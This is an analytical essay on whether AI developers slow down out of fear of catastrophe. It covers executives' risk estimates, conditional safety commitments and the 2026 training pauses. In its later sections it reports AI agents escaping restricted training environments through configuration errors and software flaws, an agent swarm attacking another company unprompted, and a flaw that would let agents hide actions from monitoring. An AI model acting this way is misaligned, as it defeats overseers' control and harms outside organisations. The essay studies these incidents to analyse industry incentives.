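Six hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. They are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, and technologies that inventors abandoned early out of fear may have left little record. The sample also couldn't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. In addition, several causes acted at once in each case.

Ethics, stigma and law can hold back a valuable technology even when its makers are safe, and the sample leaves out such cases. Grace's longer list of technologies that people have held back includes two examples. Scientists in most countries barely pursue human cloning, and American regulators banned trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The researchers had little to fear for themselves in either case.

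## What developers say they believe and would accept

A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a selfish reason to slow down only if he thinks that one could happen and that slowing down himself would make it less likely. Most of the evidence on whether developers believe these things comes from what AI leaders and their staff have said.

### How likely the leaders think it is

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed the Statement on AI Risk, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. The one-sentence statement, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It makes no promise about the speed of development, and it gives no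 probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both sign it.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in the same year that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) has video of a reporter from the celebrity news site stopping him in Washington on 30 July 2026 to ask for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low" but would not give a number or a range. "Very low" could mean 0.1% or 5%, and Gan's model gives different results for the two. Three developers who believed the risk was 0.1% would go at full speed even under a common rule, while at 5% the same rule would slow them down a little.

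Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said during the Grok 4 launch livestream on 9 July 2025 that he thought AI would most likely turn out well (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). But he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025; Scientific American, 2025).

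Musk's remark is one of the few in which a leader has talked about his own exposure to the risk, and it suggests a reason not to slow down. Someone who would rather see a bad outcome than miss it has something to lose from any delay that might outlast him. But Musk made the remark in passing at a product launch, and two years earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

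Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written the most about this. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) a real but not inevitable risk, and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

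Other prominent figures don't accept the danger at all, so sharing the risk can't make them slow down. As Amodei understands it, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, believes that AI won't turn on people unprompted because it has nowhere to get such an impulse from. Shulman and Barnett agreed that most heads of the big cloud companies see AI as ordinary business.

### Researchers and staff

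People lower down in the companies have been more willing to give numbers. The table shows three of their estimates alongside results from a larger survey by AI Impacts.

| Who | Date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% |
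| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | About 50% |
| 1,489 people in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He also said that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

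Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation. According to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. When the report was published, Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The series shows that some insiders are very worried, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

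AI Impacts' sample is much larger, but only about a tenth of the people it contacted responded. If the other nine-tenths would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6% rather than 18%. Although AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, the answers predate that summer's alarming incidents. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which a developer might survive and which might not even be a loss for him if he held the power.

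Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's impression that the wish to slow down is fairly rare. But "slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a permanent ban, and a researcher who wants the whole field to slow down may not want his own employer to do it alone.

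A researcher can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still have little personal reason to resign. At the $10 million value of a life that Jones uses, that risk costs each person $1 million, but one researcher's resignation would not remove it. If his departure lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, it would be worth $10 to him. Nanda believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would quit if he did not.

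### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A leader who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has since filed confidential draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay, though Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value.

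Caution also helps with recruitment, as Amodei openly says. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Warnings can also help a company lobby for rules that suit it. It is reasonable to suspect Anthropic of this, but the California and New York laws it supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't burden its smallest competitors.

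Pressure may also lead executives to understate their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while "I hear the same people express fear privately".

Private messages are better evidence than press interviews, since their writers were not trying to impress investors. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". So at least some of the staff are sincerely afraid. It is harder to be sure about the chief executives, because they risk little by giving warnings and might benefit a good deal.

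### Why they go on

A leader who thinks the risk is very low, as Altman says he does, needs no further reason to continue. Amodei takes the danger more seriously and gives several reasons for continuing.

One reason to go ahead is the benefit of success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. This reason would apply even if developers had no rivals. In the γ = 2 version of Jones's model, people should not accept a 10% risk of extinction for any amount of wealth, but they should accept it if AI doubles their life expectancy. A selfish leader who agreed with Hubinger about the danger could therefore still want to go ahead.

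Amodei also says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's calculations often lead to the same conclusion, that developers should move quickly at first and pause late. But anyone who wants to keep going can say the next model will be more instructive than this one, so the argument is incomplete without a way to tell when to pause.

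Distrust of rivals is another common reason not to slow down. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Down To Earth describes companies that each want to be the "responsible one" that arrives first. Tan's saviour premium rests on the same reasoning. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's strategy. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that careful practices can succeed commercially, so that other companies copy them. He believes this makes the industry safer than it would be without Anthropic. On that view, d is negative for a company that withdraws, so a company that fears catastrophe has a reason to stay.

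In January Amodei also argued that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. If one company does not build it, he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast". This makes d close to zero, so no loss, however large, can justify holding back. But if others are only nearly as fast, a pause by the leading company could still gain as much time as the length of its lead. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, because if every leader expects the others to continue, they all continue.

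Amodei's views changed during 2026. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only a "slight moderation" if export controls kept chips from autocracies. By September he was writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. A catastrophe would have killed him in either month, so his exposure had not changed. By his account, he had come to think the danger was nearer. The extra time had also become more useful. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

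### What they would accept

In May 2025 Barnett asked why developers were not lobbying for a slowdown if they wanted one. At least one developer now is. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the most powerful models should have to pass outside tests, much as aircraft do. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. The proposal covered only releases, but in November he added limits on the speed of development to his outline for a law.

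A law requiring every developer to slow down hurts a company much less than slowing down alone, because its rivals have to obey it too. In Gan's model, a developer loses by holding back alone but gains a great deal under a common rule, so a purely selfish leader could sincerely support such a law and still race until it passed.

Altman told employees at a meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, according to two attendees. He hoped companies would get used to slowing down voluntarily until the field had widely accepted safety standards. The Irish Times, which reports his remarks, also describes three obstacles: OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year, they worry that an agreement to slow down could break competition law, and Chinese companies might catch up.

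The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman publicly agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he did not expect research to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. It would also make it harder for rivals to see how far ahead a company was, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

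### When the most optimistic developer decides

Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". Even if every developer sincerely made that promise, one could still launch a disastrous system, because each would be relying on its own judgement.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each carry out a project alone, and each has to estimate whether it would do good or harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. The most optimistic person effectively decides whether the project goes ahead, and that person's estimate is often the most mistaken.

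Suppose five developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

All five developers in this example would die in the catastrophe and would do anything to avoid it, and none of them is selfish or racing. But the mistaken developer isn't afraid, because he thinks the system is safe. Fear can still help by making everyone check more carefully. If it cut each developer's error rate from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of them went ahead would fall from 41% to just under 10%.

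The 41% figure is right only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance would be only 10%. On the other hand, people who thought AGI was too dangerous to build mostly didn't start companies to build it, so the error rate among founders may be well above 10%.

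A critic can reply that the curse does harm only if the project is bad. When a system is safe, the public is more likely to benefit if any one of five developers can launch it. Giving each developer a veto would create the opposite error of blocking safe systems. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system does not |
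|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If 80% of proposed systems are safe, letting any developer go ahead leads to a dangerous launch in about 8% of proposals. Giving each developer a veto blocks a safe system in about 33% of proposals. The veto is the better of these two rules only if a dangerous launch is more than four times as bad as losing a safe system. Extinction is probably that much worse, especially since developers can test a blocked system again next year. A majority vote is better than both rules unless a dangerous launch is more than about 190 times as bad as losing a safe system.

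But competitors could not be trusted to vote honestly. A company that was behind could call the leader's system dangerous in order to catch up, so the voters would have to be people with no stake in the race.

Even without a vote, a developer can treat its rivals' restraint as evidence. Suppose it is 80% sure that a system is safe, and the system then passes the developer's own tests, which are right nine times in ten. The developer should now be about 97% sure. If it then learns that four independent and equally accurate teams have judged the same system dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.5%. But developers seldom learn this much, because companies do not share all their test results. A developer that sees a rival hold back may conclude only that the rival has run short of chips.

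## What AI companies did between 2023 and 2026

A company that promises in advance when it will stop gives its rivals more information than one that says nothing. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, which each company chose for itself. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Seoul promise made an exception for ordinary competition.

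### Promises that depend on rivals

By April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all made their safety commitments partly conditional on what other developers did. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2025 Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective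 than the rival's.

Shulman had said that each competitor counts only the risk it adds, and these clauses turn that reasoning into company policy. When several companies have the same clause, one company's lapse can release all the others from their commitments. OpenAI's last condition limits how far safety can decline, because a company that always stays safer than its worst rival can't become the worst itself.

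In a trust dilemma, a company can also help by promising to hold back as long as its rivals do, which gives them a reason to hold back too. But the rivals have to be able to see its safeguards and believe in them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a pause by the leading firm makes anyone safer, which gives some support for this condition. But Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will hardly ever have one. It would then have no commitment to pause in a close race, which is where most of the danger lies in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

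### What stopped in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The four companies were as exposed to a catastrophe after the incidents as before. The incidents may have changed how likely their leaders thought a catastrophe was, and they certainly changed what the companies could lose through lawsuits, lost customers and official investigations.

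Several stoppages followed. The table lists those with a known length.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
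| OpenAI | 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. The model can often act on a computer during this stage, so it may find a way out of its test environment. Pretraining comes earlier, takes longer and costs more. During pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of data and acquires most of its basic abilities.

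OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, a post named after its GPT-6 Astra model. The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing.

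OpenAI paused only to make sure its models would stay inside their environments, and once it thought they would, it went back to making them more capable. A developer might do this because it feared a catastrophe, since a model that can't reach the internet is less able to cause one, or because it feared another break-in. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of these incidents might lead to a lawsuit or a lost customer. Axios also reported that a senator had opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. These risks to OpenAI itself are enough to explain an 11-day pause.

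In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position and that they did not know what standards their rivals were following. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Anthropic must have trained most of that model earlier, so the release doesn't show how fast it was working that week, but it does show that OpenAI's rivals were not delaying their products to wait for it.

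On 28 September OpenAI also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers, and says OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release costs more than an 11-day pause in research because the company loses sales. But customers don't want an agent that takes unauthorised actions, and its maker might have to pay for the damage. An airline or a bank might shelve faulty software for the same reasons, without considering human extinction.

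Anthropic's summer measures went beyond the training environments in the table. In a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models after they had broken into three organisations during such tests. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited this delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Like Barnett, he expects companies to be careful for their own reasons.

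Google had a similar incident to disclose but seems to have held back less. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the calls for a slowdown, says Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The four companies would all suffer in the same catastrophe, but they responded quite differently, and OpenAI, which had the most notorious incident, stopped the most. This pattern is easier to explain by the trouble each company was in than by a danger they shared equally. However, there are only four cases, and the companies may have judged differently how close the danger was.

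### Anthropic's six weeks

The strongest evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe slows developers is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. If leading American companies are only a few months apart, a six-week delay could erase half of a company's lead. Anthropic may also have done more than its February policy required.

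Anthropic used the delay to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Moving capability researchers to safety work is a more convincing sign of restraint than a later start date, because the company also gives up what those people would have built.

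According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his footnotes that smaller-scale capabilities research had continued and would make up for part of the delay.

The delay may have cost Anthropic's owners very little. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest offering on record. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news could have moved the price, but investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. They might even have welcomed it if they were more worried about an accident or a ban than about a late model. In that case C, the cost of holding back, was small or negative, and the company could justify the delay without fearing a catastrophe.

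Gan's model gives another reason not to treat a short delay by one company as strong evidence against a race. In his main scenario, three developers are level, and a six-week delay would cut one developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. A racing developer has already chosen the speed at which the danger of going slightly faster balances the advantage, so going slightly slower leaves it almost no worse off overall. A long delay would be much harder to reconcile with a race, because the loss grows as the rivals pull away.

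The delay was small compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year with six weeks lost as it would have made in about 92 weeks at its earlier speed.

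### Barnett's question about lobbying

Barnett asked why developers weren't lobbying for a slowdown. Whether they lobby is a useful test of why they race. Developers who want everyone to hold back but feel forced to race should ask the government for a limit that binds all of them, while those who race because they think the risk is low or the benefits are large have no reason to ask.

In July 2026, before their companies had acted, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that automated AI research might bring. Sharpe had argued something close to this, and Barnett had disputed it.

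The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Someone who thinks the present pace is right could therefore sign in case a slowdown is needed later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He meant that everyone would agree and would also know that the others agree. In a trust dilemma, knowing that the others agree can matter as much as the agreement itself.

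Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours, and that by evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

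The essay's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately but made the other two depend on what other people did. He wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

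He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster of that size could ruin a company but would not kill its leaders. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if models became more powerful without better safeguards.

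On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and Gan's result on audits suggests that a scheme without speed limits may make racing developers somewhat safer without slowing them. The accord is only weak evidence under Barnett's test. Companies that wanted a common speed limit had the president's attention and signed an agreement without one, but the president may have been the reason it was left out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Donald Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, alongside the pursuit of profit and competition at home and abroad.

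Amodei gave the clearest answer to Barnett on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing. He proposed a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. If a newly trained model was much more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants the law to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He left the threshold values to the agency.

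Anthropic already imposes a waiting period on itself, which Freedom Bunker reports is 14 days long. The company would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. One would expect this from a developer that wants restraint but would lose too much by exercising it alone. It isn't proof, because Amodei presents the company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic may simply have started with a short wait to see how it worked.

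Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading companies had done much of what Barnett said sincere developers would do. Their silence in 2025 is harder to interpret than Barnett's question implied, because Amodei says his view of the danger changed in 2026. If his view did change, Barnett was right that beliefs about the danger had determined how fast developers moved. But even then, Amodei held back only a little on his own and asked for a law to require the rest, as Shulman's account of competition would predict.

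### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Companies can also want a common rule for reasons other than danger. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his argument that tests and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half.

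Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents keep out new competitors. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. Those officials could misuse that power, or the largest companies could win them over.

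Amodei answers the charge about small companies by saying that his law would apply only to frontier developers. That limit protects the makers of small custom models, whom Sacks was worried about, but it also means the law wouldn't cover any danger from their models. It helps less with a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for the tests and audits as soon as it got close.

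Other parts of the proposal fit poorly with the view that it is meant to protect incumbents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that following the rules should not protect a company from liability. A company seeking protection would usually want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. The waiting period also falls most heavily on whichever company has just trained the most capable model, because a rival several months behind could use that time to catch up.

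AI companies could want a shared limit on the pace of development even if they saw no danger in it. They spend enormous sums trying to stay ahead of each other, and a limit would let them all spend less and earn more from the models they already have. It would work somewhat like a cartel, which is why the companies worry that agreeing on one themselves could break competition law. Lobbying for a limit therefore shows that they find the competition expensive, but not that they fear it will kill them.

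When the first essay appeared, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know it had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't slow down voluntarily however frightened it was, so we can't tell from a company's failure to slow down whether it is frightened or greedy.

Holding back alone is more informative, because a company gains nothing from a cartel if it cuts its own output while the others carry on. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are therefore some evidence, though each company may also have had a private motive. Altman had also said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and would do it better as a private company. Postponing a share offering delays raising a great deal of money. But OpenAI was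 under investigation and still explaining what its agents had done, so it might have been a bad time to sell shares anyway.

Berkowitz suggests another motive. Publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsh rules written by others. Members of Congress wanted to act before the elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. For a company that expects some law to pass, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is far better than a ban.

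### From the Accord to December

According to Ya Libnan, the United States had no new law and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. More leaders were asking for a law. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, saw "no path forward without regulation". Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

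An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Amodei estimates that they are usually six to twelve months behind the American frontier, and he wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies never waited, the lead would be gone after two to six generations of models. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to extend the lead. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

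Outsiders can now see somewhat more of what the companies do. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the Accord encourages other companies to do the same. thezvi thinks this has not entirely worked out as promised, because companies want to protect trade secrets and find full access expensive and awkward to give. This kind of secrecy makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

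The evaluators have had more success finding problems than confirming repairs. In October METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

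METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, the closest thing to an outside measurement of whether a company is slowing down, shows the company speeding up. The estimate predates the announcement of the six-week delay, so it doesn't measure the delay's effect. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, but will wait longer if Anthropic itself judges that its progress on safety isn't satisfactory by then.
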